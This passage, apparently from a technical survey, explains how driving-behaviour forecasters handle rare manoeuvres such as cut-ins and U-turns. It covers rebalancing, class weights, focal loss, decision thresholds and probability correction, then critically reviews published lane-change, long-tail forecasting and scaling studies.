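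Deo and colleagues mirrored every track in their freeway data, so that a left cut-in also served as a right cut-in. Mirroring all the tracks turns 8 left and 19 right cut-ins into 27 of each. They also shifted each track 2, 4 and 6 m forwards and backwards, but not sideways, because their model learns where the lanes are from the tracks' positions. Mirroring balances left and right manoeuvres better than it balances rare and common ones, because the largest class also grows, from 110 tracks to 169.

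Mirrored tracks preserve the shape of real trajectories, but they help only where drivers behave alike on both sides. German drivers normally overtake on the left, so mirroring an overtake would train a model on a manoeuvre that seldom happens there. Deo and colleagues did not test their model without the mirrored tracks, so the benefit is unknown.

### Changing the penalty

Class weights multiply the training penalty on each example by a number that depends on its class. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* uses

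weight = (N / (K × *n*))^α

where N is the number of training examples, K the number of classes and *n* the number of examples in the class. With α = 1 and a ratio of 80:1:1, lane keeping gets a weight of 0.34 and each lane change 27.3, so every class has the same total weight. The study sets α to 0.5, which softens the weights to 0.58 and 5.2, a ratio of about 9 instead of 80.

Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, replace the raw count with an estimate of how many different examples a class contains. Suppose a class has V distinct situations. If the examples so far cover E of them, the next one repeats a covered situation with probability E/V and otherwise adds a new one. After *n* examples, the expected number covered is

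E = (1 − β^*n*) / (1 − β), where β = (V − 1)/V

and the weight is 1/E. If β is 0, all classes have the same weight, and as β approaches 1 the weights approach plain inverse frequency. The table applies both rules to some of the training counts in EgoManeuver, with the weight for straight lane keeping set to 1.

| Manoeuvre | Training examples | Inverse-frequency weight | Effective-number weight (β = 0.999) |
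|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping, straight | 35,596 | 1 | 1 |
| Left turn | 4,195 | 8.5 | 1.02 |
| Left lane change | 790 | 45 | 1.8 |
| Left merge | 83 | 429 | 13 |
| Right nudge | 8 | 4,450 | 125 |

Under inverse frequency, one right nudge counts as much as 4,450 moments of lane keeping, and a single mislabelled clip could distort training.

Cui and colleagues tested the idea on photographs, making the class sizes unequal for training and equal for testing. When the largest of ten classes had 200 times as many pictures as the smallest, weights with β = 0.9999 cut the error from 34.3% to 31.1%. On a similar set with 100 classes, the same β raised the error from 65.2% to 74.5%. They attribute the increase to the narrower classes, which contain fewer distinct examples. The smallest of those classes also had only two or three pictures, so another likely reason is that the model memorised them.

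For recorded driving, the weights depend on what one counts. In the 1-second version of highD, the classes range from about 150,000 to 36 million moments. With β = 0.9999, the effective number is 10,000 for every class, so all classes get the same weight and nothing is rebalanced. Because moments 0.04 seconds apart are nearly identical, it makes more sense to count separate lane changes, of which there are a few thousand.

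The focal loss ignores class counts and looks at how well the model already does on each example. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed it for finding objects in pictures, where a detector may check 100,000 locations of which only a few contain anything. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, then

focal loss = −(1 − *p*)^γ × log *p*

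With γ = 0 this is the ordinary penalty. Lin and colleagues found that γ = 2 worked best.

| Probability given to the correct answer | Ordinary penalty | Focal loss (γ = 2) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.87 | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.00105 | 100 times |
| 0.968 | 0.033 | 0.000033 | about 1,000 times |

Suppose a batch has 80 moments of lane keeping, each at *p* = 0.9, and two lane changes, each at *p* = 0.1. The lane changes account for 35% of the total under the ordinary penalty and 98% under the focal loss.

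The focal loss also gives extra weight to hard cases that no model can get right. With a 3-second horizon, a driver who will cross the line in 3.1 seconds is labelled "keep", so the loss heavily penalises a model that correctly notices the drift. Cui and colleagues point to this risk with noisy or mislabelled data. The focal loss also distorts probabilities. In a two-way choice where the true chance of a lane change is 10%, a model minimises the expected focal loss at γ = 2 by predicting about 31%.

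### Moving the threshold instead

Suppose a model gives a car a probability *p* of cutting in. Raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for responding is 1/11, or about 9%. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. Among cars with a 1% chance of cutting in, 99 are harmless for every one that cuts in, so responding to them all makes sense only if the response is mild, such as easing off the throttle.

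Rebalancing is closely related to this rule. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves a formula for changing the number of common examples so that an ordinary classifier with a 50% threshold makes cost-sensitive decisions. To get the effect of a 1% threshold, a developer would keep about one common example in 100. Conversely, if the real ratio is 80 to 1, training on equal classes and choosing the more probable one amounts to a threshold of 1/81 on the true probability. The developer is then in effect treating a miss as 80 times as bad as a false alarm, perhaps without meaning to.

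Elkan also argues that changing the class balance has little effect on what standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn. A paper co-written by Parra proves that, with enough data, moving the threshold is the best possible approach for models that can represent the true probabilities. In practice, the formula gives a starting point, and developers should try several thresholds on validation data. Lecture slides by SLDS LMU, a statistics group in Munich, include a credit-scoring example in which the best threshold for a tree-based model was far from the theoretical 75%.

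*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) offers a way to estimate how much retraining adds beyond a new threshold. It covers two kinds of tree-based model trained on five public datasets, none of them about driving, with ratios of common to rare cases from 1.9 to 70. One measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen rare case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen common one. Moving the threshold cannot change AUC, so any gain in it must come from the training.

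| Training method | AUC | F1 of the rare class | Average gap between stated and observed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged data | 0.850 | 0.530 | 5.2 points |
| Class weights | 0.861 | 0.533 | 5.8 points |
| Repeating rare examples | 0.863 | 0.545 | 6.4 points |
| SMOTE | 0.867 | 0.546 | 6.1 points |
| Dropping common examples | 0.839 | 0.555 | 18.6 points |
| SMOTE, then recalibration | 0.848 | 0.511 | 2.1 points |

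Dropping common examples gave the best F1 but the worst AUC. The models became worse at telling the classes apart, and F1 rose only because they predicted the rare class more often, which lowering the threshold would also have done. The other methods improved AUC by at most 0.017. For tabular data, Intharah and colleagues found no evidence that new SMOTE variants beat class weights and a well-chosen threshold when the classifier is strong. Neural networks that learn their own features from tracks or video may gain more from rebalancing, because imbalance delays their learning of rare classes.

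### Correcting inflated probabilities

A model trained on equal classes behaves as if lane changes were as common as lane keeping. Its probabilities for lane changes are therefore too high in ordinary traffic. The remedy comes from Bayes' rule and needs no retraining:

corrected probability of *m* ∝ model's probability of *m* × (real share of *m* / share of *m* in training)

The results are then scaled to add up to 1. *Finding rare objects and building pure samples* (2008) applies the same correction in astronomy, to a classifier trained on roughly equal numbers of each kind of object but meant for a sky survey in which quasars are very rare.

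If a model trained on equal numbers of left changes and lane-keeping examples gives a left change a 90% probability and lane keeping 10%, the odds of a left change are 9 to 1. If lane keeping is 80 times as common on the road, the odds fall to 9 to 80, a probability of about 10%.

| Output of a model trained on equal classes | Corrected for 80 to 1 | Corrected for 250 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
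| 90% | 10% | 3.5% |
| 99% | 55% | 28% |
| 99.9% | 93% | 80% |

After the correction, a 10% chance of a cut-in still triggers the alarm because it is far above the 1% threshold. Applying that threshold before the correction, however, would trigger an alarm at a true probability of about 1 in 8,000, because the rebalancing and the threshold would both allow for the rarity of lane changes.

*Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011), a study of decision trees, found that without the correction formula, a classifier gets better at the oversampled class but almost always loses overall accuracy. The formula assumes that rebalancing changed only how often each class occurs. This holds when examples are dropped at random, but not with SMOTE, which also changes what the rare class looks like. Liu found that the formula did not repair the probabilities from models trained with SMOTE.

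The alternative is recalibration, which fits a curve from the model's outputs to observed frequencies on separate data with the real class shares. In Liu's test, it cut the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies after SMOTE from 6.1 points to 2.1. However, it also lowered AUC from 0.867 with SMOTE alone to 0.848, which removed all of SMOTE's advantage over unchanged data (0.850). Part of this loss came from setting aside 30% of the training data to fit the curve. Liu calls the loss in AUC negligible, but that is relative to the unchanged data.

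Dropping common examples was most harmful on the dataset with a ratio of 70 to 1, where the gap rose from 0.8 points to 39.5. A control run suggests that the main cause was the small size of the remaining training set, about 50 examples.

### What three lane-change studies found

*Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* combined SMOTE-Tomek, the softened class weights and lower thresholds for lane changes on highD. SMOTE-Tomek, which adds synthetic examples and then removes pairs of very similar examples from different classes, brought the class ratio to about 29:1:1. The study trained on four recording sites and tested on two others. It tuned the thresholds inside the training data, so synthetic examples could not leak into the test.

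According to the study, the three steps together raised macro F1 by an average of 25 percentage points and recall by 40% for left lane changes and 32% for right lane changes. It did not measure the effect of each step separately. Its best model, LightGBM, is a strong tree-based classifier using a table of 99 measurements, so the threshold step alone could account for much of the gain.

The test set appears to have kept the natural proportions of manoeuvres, because the accuracy and F1 scores are consistent with each other only if each kind of lane change made up about 0.5% of the test moments at a 1-second horizon and 1.2% at 3 seconds. These shares are close to those in highD as a whole.

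Shi and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the first study's, replaced the synthetic examples with balanced batches and a focal loss weighted by effective number. These trained an LSTM, whose summary of each track went to LightGBM along with measures of how risks and gaps were changing. The final step was a cost-sensitive rule, which picks the manoeuvre *j* with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost of *j* = Σ (cost of forecasting *j* when the driver does *i*) × P(*i*), summed over the manoeuvres *i*

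Shi and colleagues do not report the drawbacks. They tested on the same held-out sites, and the 3-second scores again imply that the test data kept the natural proportions of manoeuvres. The table gives F1 scores for left and right lane changes.

| Test data and horizon | 2025 study (LightGBM): left / right | Shi and colleagues: left / right |
|---|---|---|
| highD, 1 s | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.92 / 0.92 |
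| highD, 3 s | 0.80 / 0.83 | 0.83 / 0.84 |
| exiD, 3 s | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.82 |

The scores improved most on exiD, where neither study resampled the data, so the new inputs are a better explanation for the gain than the new rebalancing. Shi and colleagues removed six groups of inputs one at a time to measure what each contributed, but never removed the balanced batches, the focal loss or the cost rule. They also report a macro F1 of 0.951 on highD at 1 second, which cannot be right, because their F1 scores for lane changes allow at most 0.946 even if lane keeping is predicted perfectly.

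Westny and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of undersampling without wasting data. Their recordings from two US freeways, US-101 and Interstate 80, contained about 79,000 examples of left lane changes, 30,000 of right lane changes and 878,000 of lane keeping. They trained several models, each on all the lane changes in the training set and a different random sample of lane keeping, as large as the average of the two lane-change classes. The forecast is the average of the models' probabilities. One model trains on about 6% of the lane-keeping examples, while five together cover about 27% and 20 cover about 72%.

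Accuracy was 81.9% with one model, 83.3% with five and 83.4% with 20. The group of 20 also detected lane changes about half a second earlier. These gains are modest, but the comparison is clean because only the number of models changed.

The test set did not keep natural proportions because Westny and colleagues discarded lane-keeping examples until the three classes were equal. In a separate experiment on a smaller selection of data, they ran a single balanced model on the discarded examples, and it recognised only 75.4% of them. In their Interstate 80 data, 94% of examples were lane keeping. With that mix and that rate of false alarms, only about 21% of lane-change alarms would be correct, even if the model caught every lane change.

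They also trained on one freeway and tested on the other, again with classes of equal size. The last column of the table covers all three manoeuvres.

| Training road → test road | Models | Recall, left | Recall, keep | Recall, right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-101 → Interstate 80 | 1 | 85.2% | 34.3% | 92.6% | 70.8% |
| US-101 → Interstate 80 | 5 | 82.3% | 47.4% | 93.3% | 74.3% |
| Interstate 80 → US-101 | 1 | 79.3% | 78.8% | 65.9% | 74.4% |
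| Interstate 80 → US-101 | 5 | 79.7% | 78.3% | 69.5% | 75.8% |

Five models did better than one, both when trained on US-101 and tested on Interstate 80 and when the roads were swapped. On Interstate 80, most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, but the five models still misclassified more than half of the lane-keeping examples as lane changes. US-101 has an extra lane for entering and leaving the freeway, so its drivers change lanes to the right more often, and a model trained there may predict too many lane changes elsewhere. Adding the vehicle's type and whether there was a lane on each side as inputs raised the recall for lane keeping on Interstate 80 to 60.6%, but lowered accuracy on US-101 from 75.8% to 73.8%.

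If manoeuvres occurred in the same proportions as on Interstate 80, the five models' accuracy would drop from 74.3% to about 50%. A model that always forecast lane keeping would score 94%.

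## Can a model learn a manoeuvre from a handful of examples?

Rebalancing and class weights give the few examples more influence in training, but they add no information about the manoeuvre. Researchers have therefore tried to use knowledge from outside the rare class, and each approach relies on a different assumption.

| Approach | Where the extra knowledge comes from | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
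| Borrowing | another dataset in which the manoeuvre is common | drivers carry it out in much the same way in both places |
| Mixing features | similar, more common manoeuvres in the same data | a blend of two manoeuvres still resembles real driving |
| Learning to adapt | training that favours quick adjustment | unusual motion in training resembles unusual motion on the road |
| Sorting by difficulty and danger | measurements of each trajectory | the measurements pick out the cases that matter |
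| Generating examples | a model of how traffic moves | the generated behaviour is realistic |
| Language models | text | knowledge of driving in words carries over to positions and speeds |

Most experiments on these methods measure errors on hard cases, such as the worst 1%. Few reduce the number of training examples of a manoeuvre and measure the effect, which would answer the question more directly.

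### Borrowing from another dataset

Recordings made from a moving test car contain mostly vehicles going straight. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Data Imbalance*, collected turns where they are plentiful. They recorded vehicle tracks at intersections, with balanced numbers of each manoeuvre, and used them to train a model that predicts the manoeuvres of surrounding vehicles. Training has two stages:

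1. The network trains on the intersection data, where it learns features that represent each manoeuvre.
2. Training then adds data recorded from a moving car, which contain few turns but many shapes of road.

Nearly all left turns at a single intersection follow the same curve, so a network could learn that curve and fail on a sharper bend elsewhere. The second stage guards against this. Jeon and colleagues report a significant improvement, mainly on minority manoeuvres such as turns.

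Turns suit this method because a researcher can film many of them at one intersection, while no similar place exists for filming swerves around obstacles. U-turns are harder to film in large numbers than turns but easier than swerves, and the model of Bao and colleagues learned them mostly from one outside dataset.

Borrowing from another place works less well if drivers there behave differently. The model that De Cristofaro and colleagues moved between Germany and Hong Kong lost a few points of accuracy. Driving can also differ at a single location. In *INT2*, a dataset of trajectories at intersections, Yan, Li and colleagues (2023) treat rush hour and quieter periods at the same intersection as separate domains, and test how well a forecaster trained on one works on the other.

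Some manoeuvres may have no counterpart in the borrowed data. *HetroD* (2026), a drone dataset of traffic made up mostly of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, includes lane splitting, in which a rider passes between two lanes of vehicles. A model would learn little about lane splitting from a dataset of cars turning at an intersection.

### Mixing rare examples with similar common ones

Parikh, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer-LMR*, borrow from common manoeuvres in the same dataset. Their model receives dashcam video of a complete manoeuvre and names what the recording vehicle did, so the task is recognition and does not concern surrounding vehicles. The procedure is as follows:

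1. A video network that has already trained on general clips of human actions trains on the driving clips in their natural proportions.
2. Training continues with balanced batches. For each clip, the program compares the network's features with those of the other clips in the batch and computes a weighted average of the others, R, in which similar clips count more.
3. The program replaces the clip's own features, Z, with *c* × R + (1 − *c*) × Z. The share *c* depends on how many examples the clip's class has.
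4. It then blends random pairs of clips and their labels. A blended example might carry the label "70% cutting, 30% overtaking".

SMOTE, described earlier, interpolates only between examples of the same rare class, whereas this method also gives a rare clip features from common classes, which vary more. Each clip's weight in R is proportional to *e* raised to its similarity, which lies between −1 and 1. A clip with a similarity of 0.9 therefore counts only about 2.2 times as much as one with 0.1, so R is closer to a plain average of the batch than to a copy of the nearest clips.

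The main test used METEOR, a dataset of dense traffic in Hyderabad, India, with five labelled behaviours. The middle column of results is for a simpler method that trains normally, then retrains only the final classifier on balanced batches. The figures for each behaviour are average precision (AP), as in the tests by Bao and colleagues.

| Behaviour of the recording vehicle | Training clips | Ordinary training | Classifier retrained | Transfer-LMR |
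|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 5,107 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.7 |
| Deviating on unmarked lanes | 1,526 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 92.2 |
| Driving in the wrong lane | 297 | 88.0 | 87.5 | 88.5 |
| Cutting | 206 | 56.3 | 59.8 | 62.3 |
| Yielding | 62 | 78.0 | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| *Average recall over the five classes* | | 71.8% | 78.0% | 81.0% |
| *Accuracy over all clips* | | 90.5% | 89.0% | 91.0% |

Average recall rose by 9.2 points, but retraining the classifier alone produced 6.2 of those points. Average precision, which depends only on ranking, rose by only 1.2 points on average. Much of the gain in recall therefore probably came from predicting rare classes more often, which a lower threshold would also achieve.

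Results for yielding, the rarest class, got slightly worse with the first video network and slightly better with the second, C3D. With the third, MotionFormer, the paper reports a fall from 84.3 to 61.3, but 84.3 is probably a misprint for 34.3, the only value that fits the reported average over the five classes. If so, yielding improved with two of the three networks.

Yielding was easier to recognise than cutting, although it had fewer than a third as many examples. Cutting follows nearly the same path as overtaking, and the ordinary model confused the two. Parikh and colleagues found a sharper contrast on HDD, the San Francisco Bay Area recordings. U-turns reached an AP of 86.4 with 68 training examples, while crossing a railway, with 71, stayed at 19.5 with or without feature mixing. A U-turn has a distinctive motion, but a car crossing a railway may drive straight on.

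Feature mixing raised AP on U-turns from 71.7 to 86.4 in one network but lowered it from 75.1 to 68.8 in another, so a single result on such a small class is weak evidence of how well the method works.

### Learning to adapt to unusual motion

*Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* presents SAML, a forecaster trained to adjust quickly to unusual motion. SAML predicts the paths of surrounding vehicles without using a list of manoeuvres.

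SAML first gives each vehicle a tail index, a single number for how unusual its situation is. The index combines five properties of the observation window: how abruptly the vehicle's speed and heading change, how curved its path is, how irregular its speed is, how close it is to colliding with a neighbour, and how much conflict the whole scene contains. Since the index needs only past motion, SAML can compute it while the automated vehicle is driving.

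The next part is a memory of prototypes, each a typical set of features for one category of motion. A small network divides the vehicle among the categories, for instance 90% common and 10% rare. Such a network tends to favour the common categories, so SAML corrects it:

adjusted shares = λ × first shares + (1 − λ) × shares that favour rare categories

The factor λ is near 1 if the vehicle closely resembles one of the prototypes and near 0 if it resembles none. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the second set of shares is 20% common and 80% rare. The adjusted shares are then 34% common and 66% rare. (The paper's prose describes an override when a rare prototype matches strongly, but its formula overrides the first shares when no prototype matches well.)

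The last part is meta-learning, which trains a model to perform well after a small adjustment. An inner step shifts the prototypes towards the current examples. An outer step then changes the rest of the network to make the forecasts accurate after that shift.

On nuScenes, SAML predicted five possible paths for a vehicle over the next 6 seconds from its recent motion and a map. The table shows minADE / minFDE (average and final error) in metres, with the worst 1% of cases chosen separately for each model. AMD is an earlier long-tail method by some of the same researchers.

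| Model | Worst 1% of cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|
| UniTraj | 7.84 / 21.69 | 1.15 / 2.61 |
| AMD | 7.50 / 18.47 | 1.23 / 2.39 |
| SAML | 6.21 / 14.72 | 1.18 / 2.34 |
| SAML, trained on half the data | 7.81 / 19.33 | 1.30 / 2.56 |

On the worst cases, SAML cut the error at the end of the path by 20% compared with AMD, but its best path still ended almost 15 m, or about three car lengths, from the vehicle's true position.

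With half the training data, SAML's average error along the path rose by 10% over all cases and by 26% on the worst 1%, so the lack of data still hurt rare cases most. Because the halving removed common and rare driving alike, it does not show how well SAML would learn a new manoeuvre from five or ten examples.

The meta-learning step matters less than the correction to the shares or the tail index. Without it, the average error on the worst 1% was 7.39 m, compared with 7.89 m without the correction and 7.87 m without the tail index. Removing any one part left SAML roughly level with AMD, so the improvement seems to need all of them together.

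SAML missed the reversing car described earlier, and in another scene it made the opposite mistake. A car stood at an angle that suggested it was backing into a parking space, and SAML predicted that it would reverse, but it moved slightly forwards. A model that predicts reversing more readily will also predict it for some cars that don't reverse.

### Choosing hard cases by more than frequency

The tail index already treats "rare" as more than a count. *SAIL*, also from a team that overlaps with SAML's, separates three reasons why a case may need attention:

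- **Prediction error:** how far an existing forecaster's closest path ends from the true position.
- **Collision risk:** the largest value of 1/TTC between the vehicle and any neighbour.
- **State complexity:** a weighted sum of the sharpest change in acceleration and the fastest turn.

The three measures pick out mostly different cases. *SAIL* compares them using Jaccard similarity, the number of cases in both groups divided by the number in either. The similarity between the top 5% by prediction error and the top 5% by collision risk is 1.4%, compared with about 2.6% for two unrelated rankings. The hardest cases to forecast were therefore, if anything, less likely than average to be among the most dangerous. Collision risk and state complexity overlapped more, at 5.7%. A developer who trains only on a forecaster's worst errors would miss most of the dangerous cases.

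The training uses these measures in two ways. A small network chooses one of four changes for each past track: simplifying it to its main bends, shifting it, deleting some points or keeping only a section. Contrastive learning then adjusts the features so that each original track stays close to its changed version and moves away from other tracks, especially those most like it.

The program also sorts the tracks into five groups by their features and moves the features within each group closer together. It re-sorts the tracks every five passes through the data, because features that distinguish rare motion take time to develop. The forecaster still trains on the original tracks, so the shifted copies do not distort a vehicle's position in its lane.

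*SAIL* reports an end error 28.8% lower than the next-best method's on the hardest 1% of nuScenes cases (1.58 m against 2.22 m). That test covers only 2 seconds of future motion, and its hard cases are those where another forecaster made the largest errors. At 6 seconds, with each model judged on its own worst 1%, SAIL's error was 8.4% lower than the best rival's. That comparison did not include SAML, whose published error on the same measure is lower than SAIL's (14.72 m against 17.21 m).

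The figures for each type of motion show where the gains fall. They are errors in predicted position after 6 seconds, in metres, with an ordinary forecaster called Q-EANet for comparison.

| Motion | Q-EANet | SAIL | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.89 | 0.78 | 12% |
| Abrupt acceleration | 1.14 | 1.01 | 11% |
| Abrupt braking | 1.15 | 1.08 | 6% |
| Abrupt lane change | 1.64 | 1.41 | 14% |
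| Sharp turn | 1.37 | 1.28 | 7% |

Forecasts of abrupt lane changes improved most, but only slightly more than those of normal driving, and forecasts of braking and sharp turns improved less. SAIL seems to forecast better in general on this test, with little sign of a special benefit for rare manoeuvres.

### Generating the missing examples

A program can also create rare trajectories. Park and colleagues made the scene variations that improved their forecaster with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise added to recorded examples. To generate a new example, the program starts from random numbers and removes the noise step by step. It can steer each step towards a goal, such as a path that swerves left.

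A generated trajectory can be physically possible but one that no driver would follow. Suppose a program changes the path of a car travelling at 20 m/s so that it pulls out 10 m in front of another car travelling at 25 m/s. If the second car keeps its recorded speed, the two collide 2 seconds later. In real traffic, the second driver would brake or the first would wait. This example would pass a check on acceleration, and a forecaster trained on it would learn that drivers take gaps like this and that the cars behind do not react.

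The SAML paper lists similar objections to generated samples: they can contain artefacts, they need validation, and they are not guaranteed to match the real world. Testing on recorded scenes, as Park and colleagues did, partly answers these objections, because their forecaster could hardly have improved on new scenes if most of the generated traffic had been badly wrong. Forecasts of particular manoeuvres can still get worse while the average improves, and the predicted probabilities need the same correction as after oversampling.

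### Using knowledge from a language model

A person who has read about a three-point turn has some idea of how to do one. In *Tokenize the World into Object-level Knowledge to Address Long-tail Events*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could supply similar knowledge. They tested it on planning for the ego vehicle, not on forecasting the movements of surrounding vehicles.

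The TOKEN system starts with PARA-Drive, a network that turns camera video into a driving plan. PARA-Drive also produces features for each detected vehicle, pedestrian and map element. A small adapter converts each object's features into a form that a language model can process like a word. The language model, LLaMA-2-7B, is small and old by current standards. It names the important objects, chooses a behaviour such as overtaking, and writes six future positions covering 3 seconds.

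The adapter first learned to represent objects by training on about 150,000 questions and answers about the scenes. It then trained on questions about which objects matter and how to respond to them, and finally on planning alone.

The nuScenes training data contained no three-point turns, and the test data had one, which supplied 25 frames. On these frames, TOKEN's average position error was 1.18 m, compared with 1.29 m for PARA-Drive. Tian and colleagues highlight a 60% lower heading error, but their figures at 1, 2 and 3 seconds average 0.42 radians for TOKEN and 0.75 for PARA-Drive, a reduction of 44%. The share of planned positions that caused a collision was 4.00% for TOKEN and 5.33% for PARA-Drive, or 6 and 8 of the 150 positions.

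TOKEN also had help that a forecaster would lack, because its prompt stated that the vehicle needed to make a left three-point turn. A forecaster would have to work out from another driver's motion that one was coming. TOKEN also got the most distinctive part of the manoeuvre wrong. When the vehicle reached the kerb and had to reverse, both systems planned to move forwards.

Tian and colleagues then added 40 synthetic three-point turns to the training data and report that the average error fell from 1.18 m to 0.73 m. But the paper gives the same position errors, at every horizon, for another version of TOKEN that received the vehicle's speed and acceleration instead of the synthetic turns. One set of figures was probably copied by mistake, so the benefit of the 40 examples remains uncertain.

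Three other rare situations did have training examples.

| Situation | Training scenes | Test frames | Error, PARA-Drive | Error, TOKEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving off after a full stop | 14 | 40 | 0.85 m | 0.65 m |
| Overtaking a parked car through the oncoming lane | 14 | 102 | 0.85 m | 0.74 m |
| Passing a construction site | 1 | 15 | 0.84 m | 0.60 m |

The overtaking result needs some caution, because the paper lists the same 12 frames of one scene for both training and testing.

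The most direct test of learning from few examples removed half of the rare scenes from training. PARA-Drive's average error on the rare test scenes rose from 0.91 m to 1.12 m, and TOKEN's rose from 0.78 m to 0.85 m. TOKEN's smaller increase supports the idea that it needs fewer examples, but its advantage may not come entirely from text. Without the question-and-answer stages, its error on rare scenes was 1.06 m, worse than PARA-Drive's 0.91 m. Tian and colleagues did not compare the pretrained language model with an untrained one of the same size, so the extra labels could explain part of the gain.

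The language model also depends on what the rest of the system detects. In one scene, PARA-Drive missed an oncoming motorcycle, and TOKEN planned to drive on as if the road were clear. In a separate scene, TOKEN's text output correctly had the vehicle slowing down and steering right, but its planned positions only slowed the vehicle.

### What the gains cost in common driving

A method that improves predictions for rare cases but worsens them for common ones might not make the ego vehicle any safer. The table compares each method with ordinary training or with another method. Errors are average distances in metres, and the two percentages for Transfer-LMR are average recall over the classes and accuracy over all clips. FEND is an earlier long-tail method.

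| Method and comparison | Rare or hard cases | Common or all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Parikh and colleagues, METEOR | 71.8% → 81.0% | all: 90.5% → 91.0% |
| Parikh and colleagues, HDD | 77.8% → 80.7% | all: 95.0% → 94.4% |
| SAML instead of UniTraj | worst 1%: 7.84 → 6.21 | all: 1.15 → 1.18 |
| *SAIL* instead of FEND, 2 s | hardest 5%: 0.66 → 0.56 | other 95%: 0.14 → 0.16 |
| Tian and colleagues, TOKEN instead of PARA-Drive | rare scenes: 0.91 → 0.78 | all: 0.66 → 0.68 |

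Error rises only slightly on common cases, but they are so numerous that these increases can outweigh the gains on other cases in an average. SAIL's error is 0.10 m lower than FEND's on 5% of cases and 0.02 m higher on the other 95%, so its average error should be 0.18 m, slightly more than FEND's 0.17 m. *SAIL* reports 0.17 m for its model in the main comparison and 0.18 m in a later one. The model's error at the end of the path was lower than FEND's on both groups of cases.

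On the highway dataset highD, SAML was less accurate than the best competing model at 1 second but more accurate at 5 seconds. Its typical error was 0.08 m against 0.04 m at 1 second, and 0.33 m against 0.43 m at 5 seconds. A few centimetres at 1 second would seldom change the ego vehicle's response, while the smaller error at 5 seconds leaves more time to react.

Because minADE and minFDE ignore each path's probability, the error of the most probable path is a better check on whether a model predicts rare manoeuvres too often. On nuScenes, this error at 6 seconds was 6.33 m for SAML and 6.87 m for NEST, although both models had the same average error for the closest of five paths. SAML's gains on hard cases therefore do not seem to come from predicting rare manoeuvres everywhere.

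## Do more data and larger driving models solve the problem?

The methods in the previous section try to make better use of a limited set of recordings. A company with a large fleet can instead record far more driving and train a larger network on it. This gives the network many more examples of rare manoeuvres, although they remain just as uncommon relative to lane keeping. Most experiments with more data and larger models concern planning for the ego vehicle, and only a few measure forecasts of surrounding vehicles.

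### Waymo's scaling experiment

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) at the robotaxi company Waymo trained 84 networks, with 900,000 to 118 million weights, on data from 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. If right merges were as frequent in this data as in the HDD recordings, it would contain nearly 200,000 of them. Each network received 5 seconds of tracks, a map and the state of the traffic lights, and forecast the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once, as motion tokens.

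The error on new driving fell along a predictable curve as the researchers spent more computing on training:

loss = *a* × C^*b* + L∞

C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, and *b* is negative. The first term is a power law, so each tenfold increase in C cuts it by the same percentage. L∞ is the loss that more computing does not remove. Baniodeh and colleagues leave its source open. Some of it may come from people driving unpredictably. Other possible sources are the overlap between training examples, which start only 1.5 seconds apart, and the simple inputs, which give each vehicle's position, heading, speed and size but not its indicator lights.

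With ten times as much computing for training, the best results came from making the network about 4.3 times as large and using about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same amount of computing, the best forecasters had about a fiftieth as many weights as the best language models. One explanation Baniodeh and colleagues offer is that most recorded driving is straight ahead, so a forecaster needs a lot of data to learn less common behaviour.

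Forecasts improved with scale for every kind of road user, but the loss was higher for other vehicles than for the test car, and it fell more slowly. The test car's own position is free of the errors that arise when cameras and lidar track other vehicles. Studies that measure only the test car's plan may therefore overstate how much scale improves forecasts for other vehicles.

Baniodeh and colleagues also tested the networks in closed loop, where a simulator carries out the model's plan and the scene develops from there. An open-loop test only compares the predicted path with the recording. After brief further training, each network drove the ego vehicle through simulated 30-second scenarios. A scenario counted as a failure if the vehicle caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell along a similar curve as training grew. Because the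 count combines collisions with differences in progress, it does not show how many crashes with cars cutting in remained.

Generating more paths from a trained network helped as well. The team sampled between 8 and 1,024 paths and reduced them to six, then scored the result with an equally weighted average over eight kinds of movement, including U-turns. The score rose with the number of samples and then levelled off, after which using the extra computing for a larger network improved it more. A small sample often misses an unlikely manoeuvre, whereas 1,024 paths almost always include one with a probability of 1%. However, the reduction to six paths can discard it, and extra samples cannot recover a manoeuvre to which the network gives almost no probability.

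### Choosing which driving to add

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, looked at both the amount of data and the choice of data. Their network plans the ego vehicle's path for the next 6 seconds from camera images and lidar. They trained it on between 10,000 and 4 million recorded examples, the largest set amounting to about 30,000 hours. In open-loop tests, the average position error followed

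error = 0.6833 × X^(−0.188)

where X is the number of examples and the error is on a normalised scale. With such a small exponent, doubling the data cuts the error by only 12%, and halving the error takes about 40 times as much data.

The closed-loop scores did not follow a power law. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 examples. This differs from Waymo's result, possibly because Baniodeh and colleagues enlarged the network along with the data, while Zheng and colleagues seem to have varied only the data. Their closed-loop test also had only 100 scenarios.

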